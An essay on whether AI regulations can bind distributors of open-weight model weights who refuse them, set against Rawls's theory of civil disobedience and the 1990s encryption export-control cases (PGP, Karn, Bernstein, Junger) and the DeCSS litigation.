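# Open-weight model distributors as conscientious objectors to AI regulation

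## What it means to refuse a rule about a file that anyone can copy

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer cannot control the copies, and people who download them can alter them, share them or use them in private. Governments have begun to write laws about what AI models must contain, do or document, and these laws depend on somebody carrying them out. Some require the developer to publish a description of the model, some require safety tests, and some require the model to mark its output as machine-made.

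Some open-source projects openly refuse to follow laws that regulate their software. Privacy Guides' *GrapheneOS Won’t Implement Age Verification* (2026) reports one such refusal, made in March 2026, when a Californian age-check law for operating systems was due to take effect the following January. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused phone system, announced that it would stay usable without identification and that they would accept losing device sales wherever regulations ruled this out. A distributor of AI weights could take the same stand. A distributor here is anyone who makes weights available for download: the original developer, someone who publishes a modified version, or a hosting site. Whether the law can bind a distributor who refuses depends on how copying works, what the law demands and from whom, and the kind of refusal.

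### What a release does

A large model has billions of weights, which are numbers set by an expensive training process. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that weights determine how a model behaves by setting how much each part of the input counts. Developers store them in ordinary files. Anyone with those files, freely available software and enough computing power can run the model without needing anything more from the people who trained it.

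Open-weight models are less open than open-source software. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets others study, change and redistribute it. Özcan and colleagues point out that many "open" AI releases include the weights but omit the training data or the full code. An outsider can then change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

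A release usually begins with an upload to a host. The central one is Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. People who download a model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital supplier might do this to teach a model medical vocabulary, while others do it to remove the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) gives the example of WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that its makers built on the open model GPT-J. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

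Someone who modifies the model can upload the result as a separate version, called a fork. Someone else can put an unchanged copy, called a mirror, at another address. Many people also run the model on their own machines, where the developer doesn't see the requests or the answers.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests to them, so it can correct a fault overnight, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Publishing the weights passes those powers to everyone who downloads them. If the developer later deletes its download page, the existing copies remain. The licence still applies, but the developer can enforce it only against someone it can find and sue. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues report allegations that Chinese users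 used them for military purposes anyway.

Although a release is final, the files can become harder to find. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive hardware, so losing the main download page is a real nuisance for a casual user, though much less of one for somebody who already has the files.

### Who might owe a duty, and which duties outlast a release

A law has to place its duty on some person or body, called its addressee. A law on open-weight models has at least five possible addressees. The developer trained the model and knows most about it. The modifier changed it and may be an anonymous individual. The host stores the files and can delete them. The deployer builds the model into a service for other people, such as a chatbot or an image site, and controls what it does. The user types the request and receives the result.

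Nobel and colleagues would add to the list. They argue that policymakers dealing with ordinary open-source software could focus on the developers who wrote the code, but that chip designers, cloud companies and data suppliers also shape an AI system, each with its own commercial reasons for opening or closing its part. Several of these firms are intermediaries, meaning businesses or networks on which distribution or use depends, as are payment companies and app stores. A host is both a distributor to which a law might apply directly and an intermediary on which other distributors rely.

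Laws about AI also differ in what they regulate. A ban on fraud applies to the fraudster, whatever software they used. A model-level rule is a legal duty about what a model must contain or do, or what must be documented about it, and this is the kind of rule a distributor can refuse. There are four kinds of model-level duty, and releasing a model's weights affects them very differently.

| Duty | Example | What the developer can still do after release | What the developer can no longer do |
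|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Describe the training data and known risks | Write, correct and publish the documents | Attach them to copies already in circulation |
| Test before release | Check whether the model helps with making weapons | Run the test late and publish the result | Let the result decide whether to release |
| Build something in | Mark every generated image as machine-made | Add the feature to the next version | Add it to old copies, or keep it in modified ones |
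| Withhold | Keep a dangerous model's weights private | Stop offering the download | Take the weights back |

The duty to document survives best, but it depends most on the developer's cooperation. Outsiders who hold the weights can measure how a model behaves, but they cannot reconstruct a list of its training data, so nobody else can write that list if the developer refuses. Testing depends less on the developer, because any competent laboratory with the files can run the tests without the developer's approval. However, a result for the original model is weak evidence of how its forks behave, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the faults that fine-tuning introduces.

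Releasing a model's weights most undermines laws that require developers to build something into the model or to withhold it. A law that requires continuing control of a model can amount to a ban on publishing it. Nobel and colleagues interpret California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as such a law. The bill would have required safety certifications covering monitoring and other obligations after release. No developer of a published model could have met these requirements, because it cannot patch the copies, enforce safeguards downstream or prevent harmful use. Because monitoring after release is hard, the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models instead emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

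Timing therefore matters to a refuser. If a distributor publishes a model first, argues afterwards and loses, it can still write the missing documents, but an order to withhold the model would come too late to achieve its purpose.

### Refusal, disobedience and evasion

Political philosophers have long distinguished types of principled lawbreaking, each with different expectations about how the lawbreaker and the state should behave. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice*, defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or policy. People who engage in it appeal to the majority on the basis of a shared conception of justice. They give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which for Rawls shows fidelity to law in general even though they break a particular law.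 Unlike someone who merely wants a test case, they are prepared to keep opposing the statute if the courts uphold it.

Conscientious refusal, in Rawls's scheme, is "noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order". The authorities give the order to the refuser personally and know whether the refuser obeys. Rawls's examples include the pacifist who will not serve and the Jehovah's Witness who will not salute the flag. Refusers may have religious or other private grounds, need not hope to persuade anybody, and would rather not have received the order. Where the refuser can hide the breach, Rawls speaks of conscientious evasion, and gives covert violations of a fugitive slave law as the example. For open-weight models, evasion needs a slightly wider sense that includes both hidden non-compliance and arrangements that put a person beyond the law's reach, such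 as moving a project abroad, even openly.

Rawls conceded that in practice there is no sharp line between civil disobedience and conscientious refusal, and that one act may have strong elements of both. A software project's refusal to add a feature would be such an act if the project also published a manifesto about it.

Kimberley Brownlee argues that the civil disobedient is more conscientious than the private objector, which reverses the usual moral ranking. *False Convictions and True Conscience* (Delmas, 2015) explains that society tends to defer more to the private objector, who looks less strategic. According to Law and Religion Forum's summary of Brownlee's book, *Brownlee, Conscience and Conviction* (2012), sincere moral conviction requires people to act consistently with their beliefs, judge others by the same standard, not seek to evade the consequences, and be willing to explain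 themselves. A project that signs its refusal and gives reasons does better on this test than an anonymous uploader who strips out a watermark. The uploader might still qualify by taking responsibility later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* includes Brownlee among the theorists who accept a covert act as civil disobedience if the agent later takes responsibility for it, as Edward Snowden did for leaking American surveillance files.

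Joseph Raz asked instead whether anyone has a right to disobey. Such a right would protect people even when they use it badly. In the encyclopedia's account, Raz held that this right exists only in illiberal states, where it makes up for the political participation that the law denies. A liberal state already protects participation, so its citizens have no general right to civil disobedience, whatever the merits of a particular breach. Raz's argument is strong against a developer who votes and lobbies in the country that passed the rule, but weaker against a developer on another continent who had no vote there. Rawls, too, confined the main theory to a society's own citizens and institutions, and more recent writers have had to add a category of "transnational" civil disobedience for people who break the laws of a state they do not belong to. Most disputes over downloadable files cross borders,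 so the classic theories fit them only partly.

The label is awkward for other reasons. Announcing a refusal before a law takes effect does not break it, and neither does leaving a market if the law covers only products on sale there. Motives are also often mixed, and a firm that believes in openness and profits from it is hard to classify. Nobel and colleagues describe Meta's release of Llama as a calculated play for strategic advantage, and they cite a 2020 survey in which nearly half of the open-source contributors who responded said that their employers paid them for the work. Rawls would not count a breach based solely on self-interest as civil disobedience, though other theorists discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deny that conscientiousness requires selflessness.

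### How the law usually treats objectors

Legal systems that accommodate conscience mostly do so by excusing individuals. Military service is the most developed case. According to *Conscientious objection to military service* (2024), a report by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), the right to object is part of freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and it entitles any individual to an exemption from compulsory military service if they cannot reconcile it with their beliefs.

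The exemption often comes with a substitute duty. The Selective Service System's *Alternative Service* describes a scheme in which American objectors whose claims succeed work for an approved civilian employer for 24 months. International standards require such service to be civilian, useful to the public, not punitive and compatible with the reasons for the objection. States may also exempt objectors without requiring any substitute service, as Norway has done since 2012. Payment is a more doubtful substitute, because the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers decided that Türkiye's system of exemption on payment was not a genuine alternative.

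One case in the OHCHR report concerns a German army major, a software engineer who considered the Iraq war illegal and refused to work on a computer program related to it. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that freedom of conscience protected the major. The ruling excused the major from that task but did not stop the army from giving it to someone else. States can usually tolerate such exemptions because they can replace the objector.

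An exemption for a distributor of weights would work differently, because a single exempt distributor can supply everyone. If a legislature requires every image generator to mark its output but excuses the distributor of one popular generator on grounds of conscience, people who dislike the marks can download that one. A substitute duty might narrow this gap, since a developer who objects to building a tracking signal into a model may not object to documenting its absence. But legislatures designed the existing exemptions for people facing compulsory service, and a project made up of a foundation, some paid staff and several hundred volunteers has no single conscience for a tribunal to examine.

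Sincerity alone does not settle the matter either. Rawls rejected the idea that the law must always respect conscience. Brownlee goes further than most legal systems by proposing a criminal defence for people who acted on deep and sincere conviction, but the state would still arrest and try them. Whether "conscientious objector" is the right name for a software project depends on what the project did, what it risked and what the law had ordered it to do.

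### Four questions inside one

Whether the law can bind distributors of open-weight models is four separate questions. Suppose a country requires developers of image models to build in a watermark, a hidden signal that marks each picture as AI-made, and a developer abroad who gives a model away refuses.

Whether the law applies to the refuser depends on how it defines a developer, whether it counts a free download from another country as supply, whether it exempts open-source projects, and when the duty starts. If these terms exclude the refuser, then refusing is not disobedience, because no law required them to comply.

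A court may be unable to reach a distributor who refuses to comply, even when the law clearly applies to them. To enforce a judgment, a court needs a defendant it can identify and some hold over that defendant, such as an office, a bank account, or a foreign government willing to help. A pseudonymous volunteer may offer none of these, while a company with local customers offers several.

The threat of a penalty may not change the refuser's conduct. Ordinary deterrence assumes that people weigh the penalty against the benefit of the breach, but civil disobedients in Rawls's sense have already decided to accept the penalty. Some conscientious refusers accept it too. Henry David Thoreau, whose refusal to pay a tax is one of Rawls's examples of conscientious refusal, went to jail for it in 1846. However, some theorists discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt that anyone can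 reasonably expect dissenters to accept heavy fines or very long sentences. A threat that doesn't deter a project's founder may also still drive away its other contributors.

The last question is whether pictures end up marked, as the law intended. They may not, even if the developer gives in and adds the watermark to the next version, because the old version stays on thousands of disks and someone can remove the watermark from the new one. Most pictures may also carry a mark even if the developer never gives in, because the large hosts drop unmarked models and the popular image services add their own marks. A government can therefore succeed on the first three questions and fail on the last, or the reverse.

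A confrontation between a state and a developer who refuses its rule therefore has five outcomes, and the state may succeed on some and fail on others. The developer may comply, pay a fine, go to prison, leave the market, win in court or hear nothing more. Intermediaries may keep serving the project or cut it off, sometimes before anyone orders them to. Users may lose access, have to use a less convenient route or notice no change. The files may disappear, survive on mirrors or spread more widely because of the publicity. A legislature may amend the law, a court may strike it down, officials may stop enforcing it, or it may stay in force unchanged while the files are still easy to find.

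## Encryption source code and US export controls, 1991 to 2000

In the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country while American programmers were putting it on the internet. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials controlled encryption software alongside weapons because foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their communications from American intelligence. The controls required exporters to withhold files, and publication defeats that kind of duty more completely than any other. The dispute also produced the argument that code is speech.

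### What the export rules covered

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption exports through its Munitions List, which named items that nobody could export without a licence. Most were weapons, but the list included encryption software. Phil Zimmermann, the programmer in the best-known case, wrote in *Author's preface to the book "PGP Source Code and Internals"* (1995) that a licence was hard to get for any encryption the government could not easily break. An exporter unsure whether an item was on the list could ask the department to decide by filing a "commodity jurisdiction" request. Americans could still use strong encryption within the United States.

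In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept only encryption items made for military use on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department still required a licence to export the items it controlled to any country except Canada, according to *Encryption Items Transferred from the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1997), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

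The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the new system in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). "Export" included putting software on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the publisher took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide it or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. American export rules generally exempt published information under the published exclusion, which matters today for AI weights. The Commerce Department did not extend this exclusion to encryption software. It did exempt source code printed on paper, but reserved the right to control printed code that a computer could easily scan.

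### PGP and the investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Zimmermann was a freelance programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado who had been writing an email encryption program for years. In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read encrypted messages. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he testified that he released the program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), before Congress could act, and gave it away "to inoculate the body politic". He passed it to friends on 5 June 1991, and it was on the internet the next day. The resolution failed soon afterwards. Zimmermann was therefore trying to prevent a future law, and the only export law he might have broken concerned where the copies went.

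The copies spread widely. According to a profile by the Internet Hall of Fame, customs agents telephoned Zimmermann in February 1993 to say they were flying out to interview him. A grand jury in San Jose began hearing evidence, prosecutors subpoenaed his email records, and he could communicate with his former collaborators abroad only through their lawyers. In November 1994 customs officers detained him at Dulles airport and questioned him without the lawyer he asked for. Zimmermann left another contributor, the programmer Hal Finney, out of the book's acknowledgements because Finney lived where American prosecutors could easily reach him.

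On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charging anybody or giving reasons. The prosecutor, William Keane, warned people "against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted in McCullagh, *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*, 1996). In *News Release* (1996), Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law. He also suggested that the government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois warned readers that exporting encryption was still illegal and that they would probably be prosecuted if they tried it. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether publishing software online was a crime.

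Zimmermann's conduct does not fit Rawls's definition of civil disobedience well. He was open about his politics, and Dubois called the release "a political statement" in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. But Zimmermann maintained throughout the investigation that he had not put the software on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world but could not say so at the time, because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. He told the Internet Hall of Fame that he was "quite guilty", since he had worked with foreigners on the second version. Zimmermann hid what might have convicted him and admitted it once he no longer risked prosecution, which is closer to evasion, though Brownlee's broader account allows for people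 who take responsibility late.

The investigation did little to restrict the use of PGP and may have publicised it. Zimmermann thought its "forbidden" flavour made it more popular. He had an interest in saying so, but the program did become a worldwide standard for encrypted email, and human rights groups used it in the Balkans, Burma and Guatemala.

### Exporting the program on paper

In 1995 MIT Press published the complete PGP source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read. Zimmermann reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban a book that anyone could find in a library. According to *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*, by the book's editor at the press, MIT Press sent page proofs to the State Department in January 1995 with a letter explaining why it thought the book was outside the controls. Prior telephoned every week or two and repeated that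 the press would export the book as usual. On 6 June, still without a decision, the press shipped copies to Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. That same day an official told Prior informally that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted the book controlled, but the official could not confirm this in writing. The government never answered or tried to stop the sales.

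MIT did face some pressure through its dealings with Sandia, a government weapons laboratory that paid it for research. In July 1996 Abelson (1996), an MIT computer scientist, described a dispute over a clause that Sandia wanted in a contract with the university. A Sandia lawyer said that the State Department was worried about MIT's lack of procedures for monitoring export-controlled material, and that the PGP book had come very close to violating the law. As far as Abelson knew, Sandia was not asking other universities for such a clause. Officials had apparently complained to Sandia about MIT even though they had not answered the publisher's letter.

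Exporting the code on paper worked, but it was laborious. By September 1995 a mathematician at the University of Bremen was planning to scan the book and asking whether German law would allow it, according to *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995). The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that in 1997 activists took the source code of PGP 5 to Norway in 12 printed volumes totaling 6,000 pages and scanned it back into a computer. Ståle Schumacher, who ran the project, insisted that "everything about this is perfectly legal". Someone had already put a copy on a Dutch server without printing and scanning it. The scanned version was online at the University of Oslo by August, and the archive there, PGPi, later listed mirrors in more than a dozen other countries.

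Publishing AI weights on paper would be far harder than publishing encryption source code. At 3,000 characters a page, a 100-gigabyte file would fill more than 30 million pages. A distributor of weights who wanted the legal protection of print would have to argue that the electronic file deserves it too, as Phil Karn tried to do for encryption.

### Karn and the diskette

In February 1994 Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* needed an export licence. The book was already on sale and printed the source code for several strong encryption methods. Less than three weeks later, the department replied that the book did not need a licence. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code. The department classified the diskette as a "defense article" and rejected two appeals over the next year, so Karn sued.

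The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn in March 1996, basing its decision in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) on deference to the President. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive put on the Munitions List. Karn argued that the bar covered only the list's general categories, and that a court could still decide whether a particular diskette fell within one. Judge Charles Richey disagreed, because that reading would let every disappointed exporter sue.

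The bar did not apply to constitutional claims, so Richey considered the free speech claim. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code. Because the government was restricting the code to keep encryption from foreign intelligence targets, not to suppress an idea, he applied the more lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a protester who burned a draft card. Under that test, a restriction is lawful if the government has the power to impose it, it serves an important interest, and it limits speech no more than necessary.

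Karn's best argument was that the restriction served no purpose, since foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which a court should not decide. He added that without the control, more encryption products would reach foreign intelligence targets. He found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently because Karn himself had conceded that typing or scanning the code took more time and effort than using the diskette.

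Under this reasoning, a rule about a copyable file can survive a court challenge even after copies are abroad. For Richey, it was enough that the control made copying somewhat harder and that the President thought this worthwhile. The government did not have to show that the control worked well.

### Bernstein, Junger and the claim that code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, first asked the State Department for permission to publish Snuffle, an encryption method that Bernstein had written and described in an academic paper and in source code that fit on four printed pages. Bernstein also used Snuffle to make a political point about the rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hashes, a common type of mathematical function, by showing how easily a programmer could turn a hash into an encryption method. The department replied that Bernstein needed a licence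 even for the paper. It dropped that claim in 1995, after Bernstein sued, but still required licences for the code and for a set of instructions in English.

Bernstein won repeatedly in the trial court and then, in May 1999, by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit. Judge Betty Fletcher began her opinion by explaining that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for machines. Cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. A computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros.

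Fletcher then rejected the government's argument that code loses constitutional protection because it performs a function. She wrote that, under this argument, "one drop of 'direct functionality'" would overwhelm any such protection. She noted that the Supreme Court had not decided the draft-card case by asking whether burning the card had kept the protester warm.

Finally, she considered the licence requirement. A rule that makes people get official permission before they speak is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with great suspicion. They expect clear limits on officials' discretion, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. The encryption rules had none of these, so she held that they were unconstitutional.

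Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. It did not mean that all software was expressive, and the judges expressed no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who export encryption code want to transfer a working tool and only a few want to discuss it. His description seems to fit most downloads, then and now, though the majority pointed out that the government had offered no evidence on how often people use code expressively. Nelson would have sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether the rules were unconstitutional as applied to Bernstein's own academic work.

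Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. The trial court sided with the government. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Junger v. Daley* and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

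The Sixth Circuit said that judges should consider what the code does when they decide how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". This test is harder to meet than the one Richey applied to Karn, and a rule might fail it if copies of the file were freely available abroad. The Commerce Department had just changed the rules, so the judges did not apply the test and sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules.

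### What precedent remains

By then the Ninth Circuit's opinion had no legal force, because the court had voted on 30 September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel and had withdrawn the opinion in its order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The larger panel never ruled, because the export rules changed before it could decide the case.

| Case | Main ruling | What happened next | Authority today |
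|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | Trial court, 1996: the control on the diskette was lawful | The appeals court returned the case in 1997 after the move to Commerce; it ended as moot in 2000 | Persuasive only |
| Bernstein | Ninth Circuit, 1999: the licensing system was unconstitutional | The court withdrew the opinion; the case went back to the trial court and ended in dismissal | None for the appeal opinion; the trial court's rulings are persuasive only |
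| Junger | Sixth Circuit, 2000: the First Amendment protects source code | The case went back to the trial court under the new rules | Binding on federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |

People began overstating Bernstein almost immediately. In June 2000, Karn wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) of two appellate courts "now holding" that the First Amendment protects source code, though one of them had withdrawn its opinion nearly nine months earlier. The mailing list Politech (2000) had already noted in April that the Bernstein ruling came first but no longer stood. Junger later wrote, in a comment in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, that his own case had become the leading one for the view that computer programs are protected speech. That slightly overstates the Sixth Circuit's holding, which was about source code.

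None of the three cases produced a lasting appeals court ruling that export controls on encryption were unconstitutional. One regional court's holding that source code is speech survives, along with a warning that the government must justify restricting it. Extending that holding to AI weights would require a new argument, because nobody writes weights for other people to read. In this respect, weights resemble the object code that the Ninth Circuit declined to discuss. A lawyer could base the argument on the fact that researchers exchange weights to share results.

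Even if Bernstein were still good law, it would help distributors against only some rules. Fletcher objected to giving officials unlimited discretion over who could publish. A law that lets anybody publish a model if they describe its training data or mark its output is not a licensing system of that kind. To challenge such a law, a distributor would have to argue that it compelled speech, a question Fletcher mentioned but did not decide.

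### Who complied

Companies that wanted to sell software abroad generally obeyed the export controls. Netscape, then the leading browser maker, offered Americans a version with 128-bit encryption keys and everybody else a version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all, while a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. When Netscape published its browser's source code in 1998, it first removed the encryption. American developers who wanted to put it back had to work out what the rules allowed. Frank Hecker's *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (2000), a guide written for them, still advised hiring a lawyer.

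Most of the harm from this compliance fell on foreign users, and it lasted longer than the law. In 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that tricked modern browsers into accepting the short "export-grade" keys that many websites still supported. Engineers were still removing this government-required weakness from a widely copied product fifteen years after the requirement ended.

MIT both complied with the export controls and resisted them. Its press sold the PGP book worldwide, but MIT offered the software for download only to Americans and tried to block visitors from other countries. Junger kept his programs off the course website while his case continued.

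Some open-source projects arranged their work so that the law did not apply. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was based in Canada and used encryption code written outside the United States. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, kept its encryption software in a separate "non-US" archive on servers abroad. This was evasion only in a broad sense, since the projects hid nothing. Users got strong encryption with some inconvenience, and the government had nobody to prosecute, but Americans could not easily contribute to the encryption code.

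Few of those involved openly broke the law, though people often describe this period as a revolt. Karn, Bernstein and MIT Press all wrote to the government before they acted, and Schumacher had thousands of pages scanned to stay within the law. People who anonymously uploaded copies to foreign servers probably committed the clearest breaches.

### Why the rules changed in 2000

In January 2000 the government dropped most of these controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any encryption software to individuals, companies and other non-government users in all destinations, and exports of retail products to governments as well. Foreign employees of American firms no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States. Karn described source code that was already public as "effectively freely exportable", though its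 publishers had to notify the government. Another rule that October relaxed controls on exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

Litigation appears to have influenced when the government changed its rules. The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department three weeks after a judge ruled for Bernstein and eleven days before Karn's appeal was heard. It announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after losing in the Ninth Circuit, and published the rule before the larger panel could decide. After each change, courts sent cases back without settling the constitutional question. But the government was not certain to lose. It had won against Karn and in Junger's trial court, and might well have won the rehearing.

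Industry lobbying explains more of the new rule's contents. In 1999 Congress was considering bills to relax the controls. Witnesses at a House hearing on one of them, *H.R. 850, A Bill to Amend Title 18, United States Code* (1999), included the network equipment maker Cisco, the Attorney General and the director of the FBI. In June the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on another, *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade (PROTECT) Act of 1999*. Bernstein, Junger and Karn had sued over publishing source code. None of them had asked for easier sales of retail products or permission to employ foreign engineers, both of which companies needed. IBM, Microsoft, Sun and Hewlett-Packard were among those that commented on the rule after it came out.

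Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case, since customers who could not buy strong encryption from an American firm could buy it from a foreign one. It also affected US rules directly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 1998 its members agreed to free mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from controls, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) implemented this along with the rest of the package.

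The contribution of defiance is harder to judge. Zimmermann credits PGP with starting the decade of conflict that ended the controls, but Muffett's *The PGPi scanning project* quotes Ian Grigg, who called the change "a tactical withdrawal from ground that wasn't sustainable". PGP was abroad within days of its release in 1991, yet the government kept its controls for more than eight years and in 1996 renewed them under another department. Uncontrollable copies were therefore not enough to persuade officials to change the law. They did make the controls look futile, which helped once companies with money and allies in Congress were demanding a change. The lawsuits did more to free public source code, since the new rules gave Karn almost exactly what he had asked for.

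The new rule also affected projects that had moved abroad. Debian later brought encryption into its main archive, which meant notifying the US government. According to an anonymous commenter in the forum thread *PGP released its source code as a book to get around US export law*, Debian volunteers printed descriptions of the software and mailed them in.

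## DeCSS and the failed attempt to remove a DVD decryption program

In October 1999, three months before the United States relaxed its encryption controls, a Norwegian teenager posted a free program called DeCSS that unscrambled DVD films. This time private companies, the film studios, led the effort to suppress the code. They sued under a copyright law that Congress had passed a year earlier and won their main case. The ruling is still an important American precedent for regulating software based on what it does, but DeCSS and its successors stayed online.

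### How the scrambling worked

The studios hesitated to sell films in digital form because a digital copy is as good as the original. They went ahead once Toshiba and Matsushita had developed the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the film on the disc. According to the Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003), a title key encrypts the film, a disk key encrypts the title key, and about 400 different play keys each encrypt the disk key. A DVD player with any one of the play keys can decrypt the disk key, then the title key, and then the film.

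Manufacturers got their play keys from an industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), under a licence that set what every authorised player had to contain. They paid an administrative fee of about $9,200 for each category of product, promised to keep the keys secret, and agreed not to build players that could copy films.

Many Linux programmers could not accept these terms because they publish their source code, and anyone could have read a key hidden in it. As a result, Linux had no DVD player in the autumn of 1999, and people could not use it to watch discs they had lawfully bought.

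Jon Johansen, then 15, worked on the problem with people he met in online chat rooms. One of them, known as "the nomad", extracted the decryption method and a play key from a Windows DVD player made by Xing. Johansen combined this with another programmer's code, added a simple interface and posted the resulting program, DeCSS, on 6 October. It saved an unscrambled copy of the film on the user's hard disk. DeCSS ran only on Windows, and Johansen said this was because Linux could not yet read the file system on DVDs. The American trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, was sceptical, and pointed out that Johansen knew people could copy the unscrambled files like any others.

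DVD CCA could have stopped DeCSS from opening new discs by withdrawing Xing's key. Johansen feared this, and was annoyed when somebody anonymously published the source code, with the key in it, on 25 October. But a correspondent named Brian Demsky had already worked out the roughly 400 play keys and emailed them to Johansen on 9 October. DVD CCA could not withdraw them all without disabling its customers' players.

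### The ban on supplying the tool

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids people to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work, and its anti-trafficking provision forbids them to supply the means. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set out that provision's terms in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001). Nobody may make, import, provide or offer to the public a technology if its main purpose is to get around a lock, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for getting around one. The ban applies even if the supplier gives the tool away. Courts can order the supplier to stop and can award up to $2,500 for each offer, and the Act carries criminal penalties.

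Congress aimed at suppliers because it feared that digital copying was too easy for the usual remedies to contain. The Act has exceptions, including one for reverse engineering done solely to make programs work together. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also exempt groups of users, but only from the ban on breaking digital locks. A film teacher might therefore be allowed to unscramble a DVD even though nobody could legally give the teacher a program to do it.

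In November 1999 the industry's lawyers sent 66 letters to website operators and their hosts, demanding that they remove DeCSS or links to it. About 25 of the sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). Johansen also took the program down after a lawyer for the studios contacted his father, then put it back the following weekend. By late December DVD CCA had found the program, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries.

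### Universal v. Corley

Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers. In November 1999 he wrote an article about DeCSS for the magazine's website and attached the code, because he thought readers would want to see the evidence. Eight film studios sued him in New York in January 2000. Two other defendants settled, but Corley went to trial.

Kaplan ordered Corley to take the program down while the case was pending. Corley did so, but kept a list of other sites that offered it, called this "electronic civil disobedience" and urged readers around the world to copy the files. The list had grown to nearly 500 links by July. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes* (2000), Kaplan conceded that the links had not broken the letter of the order, but called them "a studied effort to defeat the purpose" of it. Corley's conduct was public and political, as Rawls's definition of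 civil disobedience requires, but he obeyed the order and looked for ways to keep the program available without breaking it.

The studios had no direct evidence that anyone had used DeCSS to decrypt a film and send it over the internet. Their expert showed that it was possible but slow. He unscrambled *Sleepless in Seattle* in under an hour, compressed it, spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the picture, and took about six hours to swap it for a copy of *The Matrix* with a stranger in a chat room. Kaplan held that a threat of harm was enough, especially as connections were getting faster. Four months earlier, in Junger's encryption case, the Sixth Circuit had set a higher standard by asking the government to show that the harms were real.

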